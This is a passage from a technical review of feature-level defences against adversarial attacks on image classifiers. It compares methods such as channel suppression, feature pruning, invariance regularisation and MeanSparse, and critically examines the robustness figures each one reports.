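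where F_m(x) is the map of values that channel m produces for image x. In words, σ is the average change per position when PGD attacks the image, averaged over N images.

One method starts from a normally trained network, which is VGG-16 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It attacks the network with PGD and selects the most sensitive tenth of the channels in each layer. It then fine-tunes the last six of the thirteen convolutional layers, using PGD at 8/255 as the training attack. The loss is an adversarial training loss plus the summed changes in the selected channels between clean and attacked images, weighted by λ = 5.

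Accuracy was 39.6% under PGD and 86.0% on clean images, compared with 37.4% and 85.1% for PGD training. The gain is small, but accuracy also rose from 42.6% to 44.5% under NAttack, which uses no gradients from the network. Penalising all the channels in those layers gave only 37.9% under PGD, and penalising a random tenth gave 35.5%, which is worse than no penalty. The choice of channels therefore matters about as much as having a penalty.

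How much a feature changes under attack doesn't show how much it affects the output, so Zhang and colleagues also computed how much each channel in the last layer before the classifier contributed to the wrong class's score. The rank correlation between contribution and sensitivity averaged 0.43 over the ten classes. The two are related, but many channels that change a lot contribute fairly little to that score.

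The sensitive channels also carry much of the information the network uses to classify images. When Zhang and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive tenth of channels in a normally trained network, accuracy on clean images collapsed once the scaling factor reached about 0.7. Scaling down an equal number of other channels had little effect. Penalizing sensitive channels therefore affects features the classifier needs.

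Another result raises doubts about making features less sensitive in every layer. The first seven layers kept their original weights during fine-tuning, and their features stayed about as sensitive as before, yet the network was slightly more robust than one trained end to end with PGD. This fits Kumari and colleagues' point that a network can be insensitive to perturbations overall even if its early features are sensitive.

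Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of error amplification, using a relative measure like that of Liao and colleagues, computed channel by channel. Under a PGD attack at 2/255, the average ratio was 0.72 in the tenth convolutional layer and 4.48 after the ReLU that follows. They conclude that ReLU units amplify the error. Part of this jump may come from the measure itself. For example, a channel might have clean values of 0.1 and −2 at two positions, and the attack might raise the first to 0.6. The change is 0.5 and the absolute clean values sum to 2.1, so the ratio is 0.24. The ReLU then sets −2 to zero, which raises the ratio to 5 even though the change is still 0.5.

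### Matching the evidence for a class

The penalties so far leave out the final weights, which decide how much each feature counts. A class activation map includes them. For class c and position i in the last feature map, its value is

$$I_i(x, c) = \frac{1}{u}\sum_k w_k^c\, A_{k,i}(x)$$

where A_{k,i} is the value of channel k at that position, w_k^c is the weight that links channel k to class c, and u is the number of positions. The map shows where in the image the network finds evidence for the class, and its values add up to the class score. Halving every feature and doubling every final weight leaves the map unchanged, which closes the loophole in Liu and JaJa's penalty.

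Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved that a successful attack must change these maps by a minimum amount. Let y be the original class and y' the class the attack achieves, and let D be the average of two changes, each measured as a sum of absolute differences: the change in the map for y and the change in the map for y'. Then

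$$D(x, x') \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

where f_y is the score of class y. The proof is short. Each map sums to its class score, so a map must change by at least as much as its score does. For the attack to succeed, the score of y' has to overtake that of y, and the two score changes together must therefore cover the whole original gap. If a network gives an image a score of 8 for cat and 3 for dog, any attack that turns the cat into a dog must change the two maps by at least 2.5 on average, no matter how small the perturbation is in pixels.

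The theorem requires both maps because an attack could raise the dog score from 3 to 8.1 while leaving the cat map unchanged. A measure based only on the cat map would miss this attack. Boopathy and colleagues confirmed this by building attacks that fool the classifier while changing the maps as little as possible. These attacks could evade a one-class measure fairly easily, but not the two-class one.

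A network can lower a penalty on map changes without becoming harder to fool. For example, halving all the final weights halves the maps, their changes and the gap between scores. Boopathy and colleagues trained networks with the map penalty and no adversarial classification loss, and they report that these networks were more robust than adversarially trained ones, especially against large perturbations.

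*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Feature Matching* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2020) used closely related maps, with weights computed from gradients, but only for the true class. One class shouldn't be enough by the argument above, but the paper's loss also includes adversarial logit pairing. This earlier method by Kannan and colleagues penalises the distance between all the output scores on clean and attacked images, which keeps the wrong class's score from rising freely.

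They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 52.95%, compared with 45.87% for PGD training and 46.28% for logit pairing without the maps. They tested on only the first 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but a gap of 7 points is too large to be sampling noise. Their loss also penalises the size of the maps. Smaller maps have less room to change, which may explain some of the steadiness.

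Clean accuracy fell as Li, Feng and colleagues increased the weight on map matching, and they settled on a weight of 10 as a compromise. Matching maps at an earlier layer instead raised robust accuracy slightly but sharply reduced clean accuracy.

### Why matching can cost clean accuracy

The easiest way for a network to give a clean image and its attacked version the same features is to give every image the same features. The penalty for differences between the two sets of features is then zero, but the network cannot classify anything. The classification loss prevents this, but a network can still reduce the penalty by making its features less informative.

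In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with a classification loss on the attacked image, another on the clean image, and a penalty on the cosine distance between the two images' feature vectors. The average cosine similarity between clean and attacked features reached 0.9985 (an angle of about 3 degrees), compared with 0.9423 (about 20 degrees) in a network with plain PGD training. But in a two-dimensional plot of the features, the classes overlapped more than they did with the method Waseda and colleagues eventually chose.

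Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so the network can't reduce the penalty by shrinking them. But a large feature that is the same for every image can keep the cosine high even when an attack changes the other features. Suppose an image has the features (1, 0) and the attack turns them into (0, 1). The cosine is 0, the lowest possible value for nonnegative features. Now add a third feature that equals 10 for every image. The vectors become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. The penalty almost vanishes, although the attack changes the two features that distinguish images as much as before.

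A second problem is that minimizing an ordinary distance moves both feature vectors, which can make the clean image harder to classify. Suppose a feature is 3 on a clean image and 1 on its attacked version, and the classifier is correct only when the value is above 2. If both values move halfway, they meet at 2, which puts the clean image on the decision boundary too. Moving only the attacked value would leave both at 3, where both images are classified correctly.

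Waseda and colleagues express the two pulls as separate terms:

$$D(z', z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D(z', \mathrm{sg}(z)) + D(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z)\big)$$

Here z holds the clean features, z' holds the attacked ones, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the vector inside it as a constant. The first term, called "purification", pulls the attacked features towards the clean ones. The second, called "corruption", pulls the clean features towards the attacked ones.

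To test whether the second term does harm, they compared the gradient of the matching loss with that of the classification losses. With two-sided matching, the two gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions and conflicted for over 40% of the network's parameters. Minimising only the second term made the conflict strong, while minimising only the first largely removed it.

### One-sided matching and separate statistics

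The obvious fix is to keep only the first term. The loss then no longer pulls the clean features directly towards the attacked ones, although the clean features can still change because both images pass through the same weights.

The other change is to batch normalisation. Clean and attacked images have different feature statistics, so statistics averaged over both may not suit either. Waseda and colleagues therefore gave the network separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, and shared all the other weights. At test time every image goes through the layers for attacked images, since nobody knows in advance which images are attacked.

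The experiments covered all four combinations on ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-34-10. The networks were trained with ten-step PGD, with the matching loss applied to the last layer of features, and tested against AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 83.77 | 42.42 | 86.06 | 46.26 |
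| Two-sided, shared statistics | 82.93 | 46.50 | 86.25 | 41.17 |
| One-sided, shared statistics | 82.47 | 45.21 | 86.60 | 42.04 |
| Two-sided, separate statistics | 84.35 | 47.96 | 87.13 | 47.31 |
| One-sided, separate statistics | 85.51 | 49.30 | 88.27 | 47.98 |

Ordinary two-sided matching helped the smaller network but left the larger one 5 points less robust than it was with plain PGD training. Matching features can therefore reduce robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy.

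The conflict between gradients predicts these results poorly. On ResNet-18, one-sided matching raised the cosine between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, yet both accuracies fell. Both rose with separate normalisation statistics, which raised the cosine only to 0.14. Waseda and colleagues explain the first result by the fact that one-sided matching is a weaker penalty, so clean and attacked features drift further apart while they share statistics. On this account, one-sided matching helps only once the normalisation problem is solved.

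In a further test, Waseda and colleagues changed only the normalisation layers of a finished network, switching it to those for clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. The clean features used as a target in training come from these layers, so they differ from the features the network computes for clean images at test time, when it uses the other set. The method works despite this mismatch, or perhaps partly because of it, since the target comes from a version of the network that is more accurate on clean images.

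Their last addition is a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones, and the matching loss then applies to its prediction. The attacked features therefore no longer have to equal the clean ones, as long as the network can predict the clean ones from them. On ResNet-18, this addition raised clean accuracy from 85.51% to 87.23% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at 49.30%.

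The complete method matches several late layers at once. Over five runs on ResNet-18, it averaged 87.82% accuracy on clean images and 49.02% under AutoAttack. It improved both accuracies, but the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features was 0.9450, only slightly above the 0.9423 for plain PGD training. The version with the highest similarity had lower accuracy both on clean images and under AutoAttack.

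Methods that take their target from a second network show the same pattern. LBGAT, by Cui and colleagues, trains the defended network to give attacked images the outputs that a normally trained network gives the clean versions. In tests by Waseda and colleagues, it reached 85.00% clean accuracy and 48.85% under AutoAttack, with a cosine similarity of only 0.9236. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the second network helps because it has its own weights and statistics, which avoids both problems.

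These gains depend heavily on the baseline. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) also trained ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and their baseline reached 46.74% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.42% for Waseda and colleagues' baseline. Wang, Ye and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD, which may account for much of the difference. Against the stronger baseline, Waseda and colleagues' 6.6-point gain in robustness would shrink to about 2.3 points, though the gain in clean accuracy would still be nearly 5 points.

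### Letting features move in proportion

Wang and colleagues question the aim of matching itself. A robust network has to keep its answer under attack, but they argue that its features should be free to change with the image. Their ideal, which they call robust alignment, is that

$$h(x + \mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x') - h(x)\big)$$

for every layer h and every μ between 0 and 1, where Δ = x' − x is the full perturbation. If the whole perturbation moves a feature by 4, a quarter of it should move the feature by 1. A feature that doesn't move at all also satisfies the equation, so the ideal permits steady features without requiring them. What it excludes is a feature that stays put for most of the way and then jumps.

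The method attacks two augmented versions of an image, such as two different crops. It then trains the network so that its prediction on a mixture of the two attacked versions matches the same mixture of its predictions on the two clean versions. This consistency term is used instead of training on the equation directly, and it compares only output probabilities, although the stated goal concerns hidden layers.

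Wang and colleagues also prove that the term penalises the second and higher derivatives of the network's output but not the first, so it discourages curvature, much like GradAlign. But the proof assumes that the perturbation radius shrinks to zero, so it describes how close to linear the output is between the two augmented images. It guarantees much less about the path from a clean image to its attacked version.

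Wang and colleagues based the second part of their method on an experiment with borderline images, which the network classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies under a tenth of the usual perturbation. Changing the strength of the training attack on these images affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. The method therefore uses a training attack of 0.8/255 on borderline images and the full 8/255 on the rest.

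On ResNet-18, the two parts together raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69%. They raised accuracy from 50.34% to 53.50% under 100-step PGD, but only from 46.74% to 47.94% under AutoAttack, so the gain was less than half as large under the stronger test. An older consistency method, which compares predictions on two attacked augmentations of the same image, had already reached 47.72% under AutoAttack. The 0.22-point difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

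The method did somewhat better when added to ReBAT, a stronger training recipe. With a slightly different 18-layer network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 51.65%, and clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%. Each part of the method helped when Wang and colleagues tested it alone, so the consistency term accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Aligning gradients with features

A few methods try to make features more stable without training on attacked images. For example, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) penalise changes in features under random noise in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*. They expect this to bring the loss gradients near each image close to zero, which could mask the gradients instead of removing the adversarial examples.

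Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, act on the direction of the gradient. For each of the first three layers they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's features, and they reward the network when this gradient points the same way as the features themselves:

$$L_{total} = L_{task} + \sum_i \beta_i\,\big(1 - \cos(F_i, \nabla_{F_i} L_{task})\big)$$

They reason that if the gradient is parallel to the image x, a small perturbation at right angles to x doesn't change the loss, to a first approximation. A perturbation parallel to x only makes the existing pattern stronger or weaker, which they assume does little harm.

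This argument has a gap. By the same arithmetic as for a single feature, an attack can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. That sum depends on the gradient's size, not on whether the gradient aligns with the image. The assumption about parallel perturbations is also hard to reconcile with the alignment. If making the pattern stronger or weaker had no effect on the loss, the gradient would have no component along the image.

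The experiments used small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues attacked only test images that all the compared networks had classified correctly, so their percentages are higher than ordinary robust accuracies would be. DeepDefense reached 74.57% under PGD, compared with 24.62% for adversarial training. It also scored higher under FGSM (77.86% against 53.17%) and under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size (57.82% against 42.52%).

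The order reversed under targeted APGD, which tries to push each image into particular wrong classes. DeepDefense's accuracy fell to 19.35%, while adversarial training kept 28.04%. The 55-point drop between two attacks that both follow gradients suggests that the network still has adversarial examples but makes them harder for some attacks to find. Square, an attack that uses no gradients, also reduced DeepDefense's accuracy more than PGD did, to 57.25%, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

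The alignment was also much weaker on new images. In the first three layers, the cosine was about 0.94 on training images and about 0.53 on test images.

The 86.54% accuracy that Lin and colleagues report for DeepDefense under AutoAttack can't be right. The same row gives 86.34% for a network with no defence, but APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, reduces that network's accuracy to 0.12% on its own. AutoAttack also includes the targeted version of APGD, so a run that worked correctly would probably have left DeepDefense with less than 20%.

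## Is it better to remove fragile features than to steady them?

A feature penalty keeps fragile features and is meant to stop an attack from moving them, while pruning removes them. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) tested both in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*. On CIFAR-10, removing features raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points, while penalising their movement raised it by only 1.7 points. On MNIST the two methods did about equally well. Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 may come from how the networks started training, and a later comparison under AutoAttack found almost no difference between the two methods.

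### Vulnerability and the penalty on it

Madaan and colleagues define the vulnerability of a feature as its average absolute change under attack, much like Zhang and colleagues' neuron sensitivity:

$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|z_{lk} - \tilde z_{lk}\big|$$

Here z is the value of feature k in layer l on a clean image, and z̃ is its value on the attacked version. The vulnerability V of the whole network is the average over the features in each layer, then over the hidden layers, so each hidden layer counts equally regardless of how many features it has.

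The vulnerability suppression loss adds V to the usual training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta \odot M, x, y) + \lambda V$$

J is the classification loss on clean and attacked images, and M is a mask, explained below, that switches features off. Apart from the mask, this is close to the 2018 penalty of Li and colleagues. The main difference is that Li and colleagues squared each change, so their penalty pushed hardest on the features that moved most and hardly at all on those that moved a little. The vulnerability loss uses absolute changes, so it pushes equally on changes of any size. It also uses raw feature values, so a network can reduce the loss by shrinking its features.

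### Learning which features to remove

To remove features, Madaan and colleagues give each neuron or channel a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. There are too many combinations of switches to try them all, so training learns a probability π that each switch is on. This is a form of beta-Bernoulli dropout. A Bernoulli draw is a single on-or-off outcome, and a beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability. The method starts from the assumption that nearly every switch is off, and it keeps a feature only if the feature helps enough to outweigh that assumption.

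The mask has its own objective:

$$\min_M \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta \odot M, \tilde x, y)\big] + \beta\, D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the classification loss on attacked images. The second measures how far q, the learned distribution over switches, has moved from the starting assumption p, so a larger β removes more features.

A hard switch gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a slight change in π usually leaves the switch where it was. Training therefore uses a soft version:

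$$m = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big)\right)$$

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and τ is a small constant. Suppose π is 0.9 and τ is 0.1. If u comes out as 0.3, m is above 0.999, and if u comes out as 0.05, m is about 0.0006. The switch is more on than off whenever u exceeds 0.1, which happens 90% of the time, and m still varies smoothly with π.

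The procedure starts from a normally trained network. Each step uses PGD to perturb a batch of images against the network with its current mask, then updates the weights using the first objective and the mask using the second. At the end, Madaan and colleagues delete the features whose switches almost never come on. This removed 77% of the units on CIFAR-10 and 84% on MNIST.

The mask's objective doesn't include a measure of how vulnerable each feature is. The mask can therefore keep a feature that changes a lot under attack if it helps to classify attacked images, and remove a perfectly steady one that doesn't help. This makes the method a weaker test of removing fragile features than its description suggests.

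### What the ablation found

The MNIST experiments used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, at radius 0.3, with 20 PGD steps in training. The CIFAR-10 experiments used VGG-16 at radius 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255, with 10 steps in training. The test attack was 40-step PGD with random restarts. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD |
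|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.14 | 88.03 | 87.50 | 49.85 |
| With vulnerability penalty | 99.24 | 90.36 | 87.44 | 51.52 |
| With pruning | 98.64 | 90.12 | 88.36 | 55.63 |
| With both | 99.05 | 91.31 | 88.18 | 56.21 |

The standard deviations under PGD are mostly between 0.4 and 0.9 points, so the four-point advantage of pruning over the penalty on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the noise. The penalty's 0.24-point advantage on MNIST could easily be noise. Adding the penalty to a pruned CIFAR-10 network gained only another 0.6 points, which could also be noise.

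Pruning also slightly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, although Zhang and colleagues had found that scaling down the most sensitive tenth of the channels in a normally trained network destroyed its clean accuracy. The difference is that they changed the network after training, whereas the weights that remained during pruning could adjust as features were removed.

Lower vulnerability (V) doesn't explain why pruning did better, since the penalty alone reduced V on CIFAR-10 from 0.050 to 0.024 and pruning alone reduced it to 0.022. V also makes pruned networks look steadier than their surviving features are, because a deleted feature can't move and so adds a zero to the average. With both methods together, V was 0.019 with 77% of the units gone. If the deleted units count in the average, as the paper's explanation implies, the surviving features moved by roughly 0.019/0.23 = 0.08, which is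 more than the 0.050 for ordinary adversarial training. This estimate is rough because the share of deleted units varies between layers, but it suggests that the features left after pruning weren't unusually steady.

### How much of the gain comes from pruning?

Some of pruning's gain probably comes from starting with a normally trained network. Madaan and colleagues ran adversarial training from such a network on CIFAR-10 without pruning, and it reached 52.25% under PGD. That is 2.4 points above their ordinary adversarial training and slightly above the result for the penalty alone. Pruning gained 3.4 points over this baseline, compared with 5.8 over ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, starting from a trained network made almost no difference.

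How much pruning helps depends on how it is done. An earlier method that combined adversarial training with the removal of individual weights reached only 47.37% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, below adversarial training without pruning, and its clean accuracy fell to 78.15%. Madaan and colleagues also tried learning the mask on clean images and freezing it before adversarial training, which improved robustness only marginally and lowered clean accuracy. Pruning therefore seems to help most when features are chosen by their value on attacked images while the weights are still changing. Even then, replacing the beta-Bernoulli mask with another kind of learned mask reduced the combined method's accuracy under attack from 56.21% to 53.41%.

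A smaller network may also overfit less to the attacks used in training, which would raise robust accuracy whether or not the deleted features were fragile. The experiments don't separate this effect from the others.

Raising the number of PGD steps to 1,000 left accuracy at 56.16%, and adversarial examples transferred from another network were much weaker than direct ones. Both results are good signs that the robustness is real, but extra PGD steps add little once the attack has converged, and Madaan and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack.

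### Turning channels down for each image

Pruning removes a feature for every image. A channel that causes errors on cats may still help the network recognize trucks, so some later methods choose which channels to suppress for each image. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) first counted how often images of one CIFAR-10 class activated each of the 512 channels in the last hidden layer. In a normally trained network, attacked images frequently activated channels that clean images of that class rarely activated. Adversarial training narrowed the difference, but attacked images still activated many of the rarely used channels.

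Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) inserts a small extra classifier at a hidden layer. The classifier averages each channel over its positions and predicts the class from those averages, using one weight per channel for each class. The network then multiplies each channel by its weight for one class and passes the result to the next layer. That class is the true class during training and the extra classifier's prediction at test time.

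The training loss includes the extra classifiers:

$$L = \ell(p, y) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \ell(\hat p_s, y)$$

where p is the network's final prediction on the attacked image, p̂ₛ is the prediction of the extra classifier at the s-th chosen layer, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. This has no term for feature distortion. Any steadying comes from the suppression itself.

On ResNet-18, CAS raised clean accuracy from 84.27% to 86.79% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.50% to 48.88%. With the extra classifier but no suppression, PGD accuracy was 44.20%, so the improvement depends on the suppression. CAS worked best in the last block of the network. In the second block it reduced PGD accuracy to 40.26%, probably because features that early don't predict the class well enough to choose the right weights.

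Accuracy under the gradient-free NAttack rose from 45.05% to 83.32%, which looks too good because it is only 3.5 points below clean accuracy. The way CAS chooses its weights may explain this.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with weights (0.9, 0.1) for cat and (0.1, 0.9) for truck. If an image gives the values (3.0, 2.9), the cat score is 2.99 and the truck score is 2.91. The extra classifier picks cat, so the channels are multiplied by the cat weights and the next layer receives (2.7, 0.29). An attack that changes the values to (2.9, 3.0) reverses the two scores, so the classifier picks truck and the next layer receives (0.29, 2.7). The attack changes each channel by 0.1 before the suppression and by 2.41 after it.

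Until the choice flips, though, the later layers receive strong evidence for cat, and a gradient computed from the final output contains no information about how to flip the choice. An attack on the final output can therefore fail even when a very small change to the hidden values would succeed. The obvious response is to attack the extra classifier.

### Attacking the extra classifier

Bai and colleagues tried this and still found a small advantage for CAS, with 47.99% accuracy under PGD compared with 46.50% for adversarial training. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) put CAS at two layers and tested it against a wider range of attacks. The attacks differed in how much weight they gave to the final prediction and to the extra classifiers, and the paper kept the result that was worst for the defence.

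When PGD attacked only the final prediction, the CAS network's accuracy was 88.45%, higher than its clean accuracy of 86.73%. When PGD attacked only the first extra classifier, accuracy fell to 45.29%, compared with 46.62% for ordinary adversarial training. CAS also did slightly worse than adversarial training under two of AutoAttack's attacks, with 42.70% against 44.00%. In these tests, CAS provided no robustness beyond that of ordinary adversarial training, though it was still about two points more accurate on clean images.

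### Keeping channels for two classes

Yan and colleagues' own method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), also places an extra classifier at a hidden layer, but it uses gradients to decide which channels matter. For each channel it computes

$$g = \nabla_\delta \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} A(z+\delta)_i$$

where A(z) gives the extra classifier's class scores for the hidden values z, and δ shifts all the values in a channel by the same amount. The sum covers the k classes with the highest scores. A positive g means that strengthening the channel raises those scores, and a negative g means that it lowers them. A softmax then turns these numbers into multipliers, so channels with negative g end up close to zero.

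Yan and colleagues found that attacked images activated many channels with negative weights for the true class much more strongly than clean images did in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Setting the multipliers close to 0 or 1 according to the sign of g raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.64% to 49.87%. The softmax version, which also gives the most relevant channels larger multipliers than the mildly relevant ones, reached 51.23%.

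Accuracy rose from 47.24% with k = 1 to 51.23% with k = 2. With k = 1, the whole network failed exactly when its extra classifier did. In an ordinary adversarially trained network, the true class came first on 46.62% of PGD images but was among the first two on 71.71%. Keeping the channels for both leading classes lets the later layers correct a wrong first guess, whereas CAS makes such corrections very difficult. When PGD attacked only the extra classifiers, the k = 2 network still labelled 54.96% of images correctly, although the extra classifiers were right on only 48.72%.

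CIFS has no weak spot like the one in CAS. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed between 51.23% and 54.96% no matter where the attack was aimed. Under the same two attacks from AutoAttack, its accuracy was 46.20%, which is 2.2 points above adversarial training, but this test used only 2,000 images.

Most of this gain comes from CIFS slowing overfitting. Adversarial training tends to overfit late in training, and these comparisons use the last checkpoint. When Yan and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each ResNet-18 instead, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 49.76% with CIFS and 49.47% without it. For a larger network, the best checkpoint was about two points worse with CIFS, at 52.03% against 54.17%. Stopping training early has much the same effect as CIFS and needs no extra classifier. CIFS also lowered robustness by five points when they combined it with TRADES, a popular variant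 of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

### From whole channels to single values

A channel contains a value for each position in the image, and an attack may disturb some of these values more than others. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) therefore scales individual values instead of whole channels. Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *FGAA*, with fine-grained activation alignment. It works like CAS and uses the same kind of training loss, but its extra classifier has a separate weight for every position in every channel. A layer of 512 channels with 4 by 4 positions each therefore needs 8,192 weights per class instead of 512.

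The reported results for FGAA are very high. A ResNet-18 using it reached 86.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 62.18% under 20-step PGD and 62.68% under AutoAttack. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which targets the margin between class scores, it reached 86.62%.

That last figure is higher than the clean accuracy. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack that raises accuracy isn't working properly. The AutoAttack figure is also doubtful because, like the DeepDefense figure, it is higher than the accuracy under a weaker attack. The same table gives 56.20% for plain adversarial training, whereas other researchers' comparable networks reach about 42% to 47%.

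Kuang and colleagues also attacked different parts of the network, which gave more informative results. The table below shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD. The first two rows come from Yan and colleagues and the third from Kuang and colleagues, each with its own baseline.

| Method | Clean | Attack on final output only | Most damaging target | Adversarial training alone |
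|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 86.73 | 88.45 | 45.29 | 46.62 |
| CIFS | 83.86 | 52.64 | 51.23 | 46.62 |
| FGAA | 86.19 | 92.34 | 40.92 | 45.50 |

FGAA has the same weakness as CAS, but more severely. Attacks on its first extra classifier did the most damage, and one with 100 steps reduced accuracy to 38.48%, compared with 42.75% for plain adversarial training. The main results come from an attack that weights the final prediction and the extra classifiers as in training. An attacker has no reason to keep those weights, so the lower figures are better estimates of robustness. Since different attacks fool different images, the true figure may be lower still.

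### Separating out the misleading features

Methods that choose weights according to a predicted class add a decision that an attacker can reverse. *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a separation step used only during training. The method fine-tunes a normally trained network on PGD examples for 20 passes through the data. In this step, two linear maps turn the attacked image's last hidden features into two vectors. One, f₁, should contain what the network needs to recognise the image, and the other, f₂, should contain what the attack has confused.

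The training uses three losses. The first trains the map for f₂ so that the final classifier assigns f₂ to the most likely wrong class. This loss updates only that map, so the rest of the network doesn't learn to make mistakes. The second pushes f₁ away from the direction of f₂. The third trains the network to classify f₁ correctly and pulls f₁ towards the features that the original, normally trained network produces for the clean image.

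After training, Zhou and colleagues discard f₂ and multiply the map for f₁ into the final classifier. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one, so the finished network has no extra module to attack. It also has no separate step that removes misleading features, so they are gone only to the extent that training changed the hidden layers and the final weights.

Zhou and colleagues separately tested removing fragile features and steadying them, which gives the closest comparison of the two under AutoAttack. These are their CIFAR-10 results on ResNet-18, in percent.

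| Fine-tuning | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.93 | 51.40 | 45.48 |
| With separation | 84.63 | 52.68 | 46.88 |
| With alignment to clean features | 84.61 | 51.71 | 46.81 |
| With both | 84.88 | 52.70 | 47.40 |

Separation did about one point better than alignment under PGD, but under AutoAttack, a stronger test, they differ by only 0.07 points, or seven test images. Combining them gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7-point sum of their separate gains, so they probably fix some of the same errors.

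The comparison is imperfect because "removing" here means pushing one learned vector away from another, a much milder change than deleting three quarters of the network. Some of what the method tries to remove is also information about the right class. The final classifier could still label 39% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly from the confused features, f₂, alone, nearly four times the rate of random guessing.

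That is an argument for repairing fragile features where possible. Zhou and colleagues describe one such method, the feature separation and recalibration module that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2023. It also separates out the non-robust activations, but then recalibrates the features.

The whole procedure, including the initial normal training, took about a third as long as PGD training. On ResNet-18 it was less robust than TRADES, which reached 48.52% under AutoAttack, though with 82.37% clean accuracy. On a larger network, the procedure reached 51.62%, compared with 49.22% for TRADES and 48.49% for plain fine-tuning.

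### Removing small fluctuations after training

MeanSparse leaves every feature in place and removes only its small fluctuations. Amini and colleagues add the following rule before each activation function of an adversarially trained network, without changing any weights:

$$a^{out} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a^{in} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a^{in} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here μ and σ are the channel's average and standard deviation over the training images. Both can be computed in one pass. The whole network shares a single α. Amini and colleagues try a range of values for it and keep the one that gives the most robustness without hurting clean accuracy.

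They reason that values near a channel's average are the most common, and that common values carry little information. Removing these variations should therefore barely affect the classifier but stop an attacker from using them. The argument is loose, because a common value can still help distinguish two classes. If a channel is usually 0.9 for cats and 1.1 for dogs, both values are close to the average. A large enough α would erase the difference, so it is important to keep α small.

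MeanSparse's rule blocks some changes to a feature but enlarges others. Suppose a channel has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.2, so that every value from 0 to 0.4 becomes 0.2. An attack that moves the channel from 0.1 to 0.35 then has no effect. But if the attack moves it from 0.35 to 0.45, the output jumps from 0.2 to 0.45, so a change of 0.10 becomes one of 0.25. MeanSparse can work only if the changes it blocks matter more than the ones it enlarges.

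MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points on a network that was already the most robust available, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This put it at the top of Bunzel's list for CIFAR-10. Against attacks limited by the total (ℓ2) size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, the gain was larger, from 84.97% to 87.28%.

The main reason for caution is that the rule's output is constant near the average, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues say they add the rule after training because the weights could hardly learn through it. Gradient-based attacks have the same difficulty, which can make a defence look stronger than it is, and earlier defences with similar rules have failed for this reason. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer. In Bai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it had an accuracy of 50.72% under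 20-step PGD but only 16.72% under a stronger version of PGD designed for such defences.

MeanSparse is unlikely to fail that badly. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, and the underlying network had 73.71% robust accuracy without the new rule. If the whole gain came from gradient masking, the true figure would probably be close to 73.71%. But the gain is only 1.6 points, which a little masking could produce. A suitable adaptive attack would apply the rule when computing the network's output but ignore it when computing gradients, so that the gradients would still indicate which way to push values near the average.

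## What happens when the training attack targets hidden layers?
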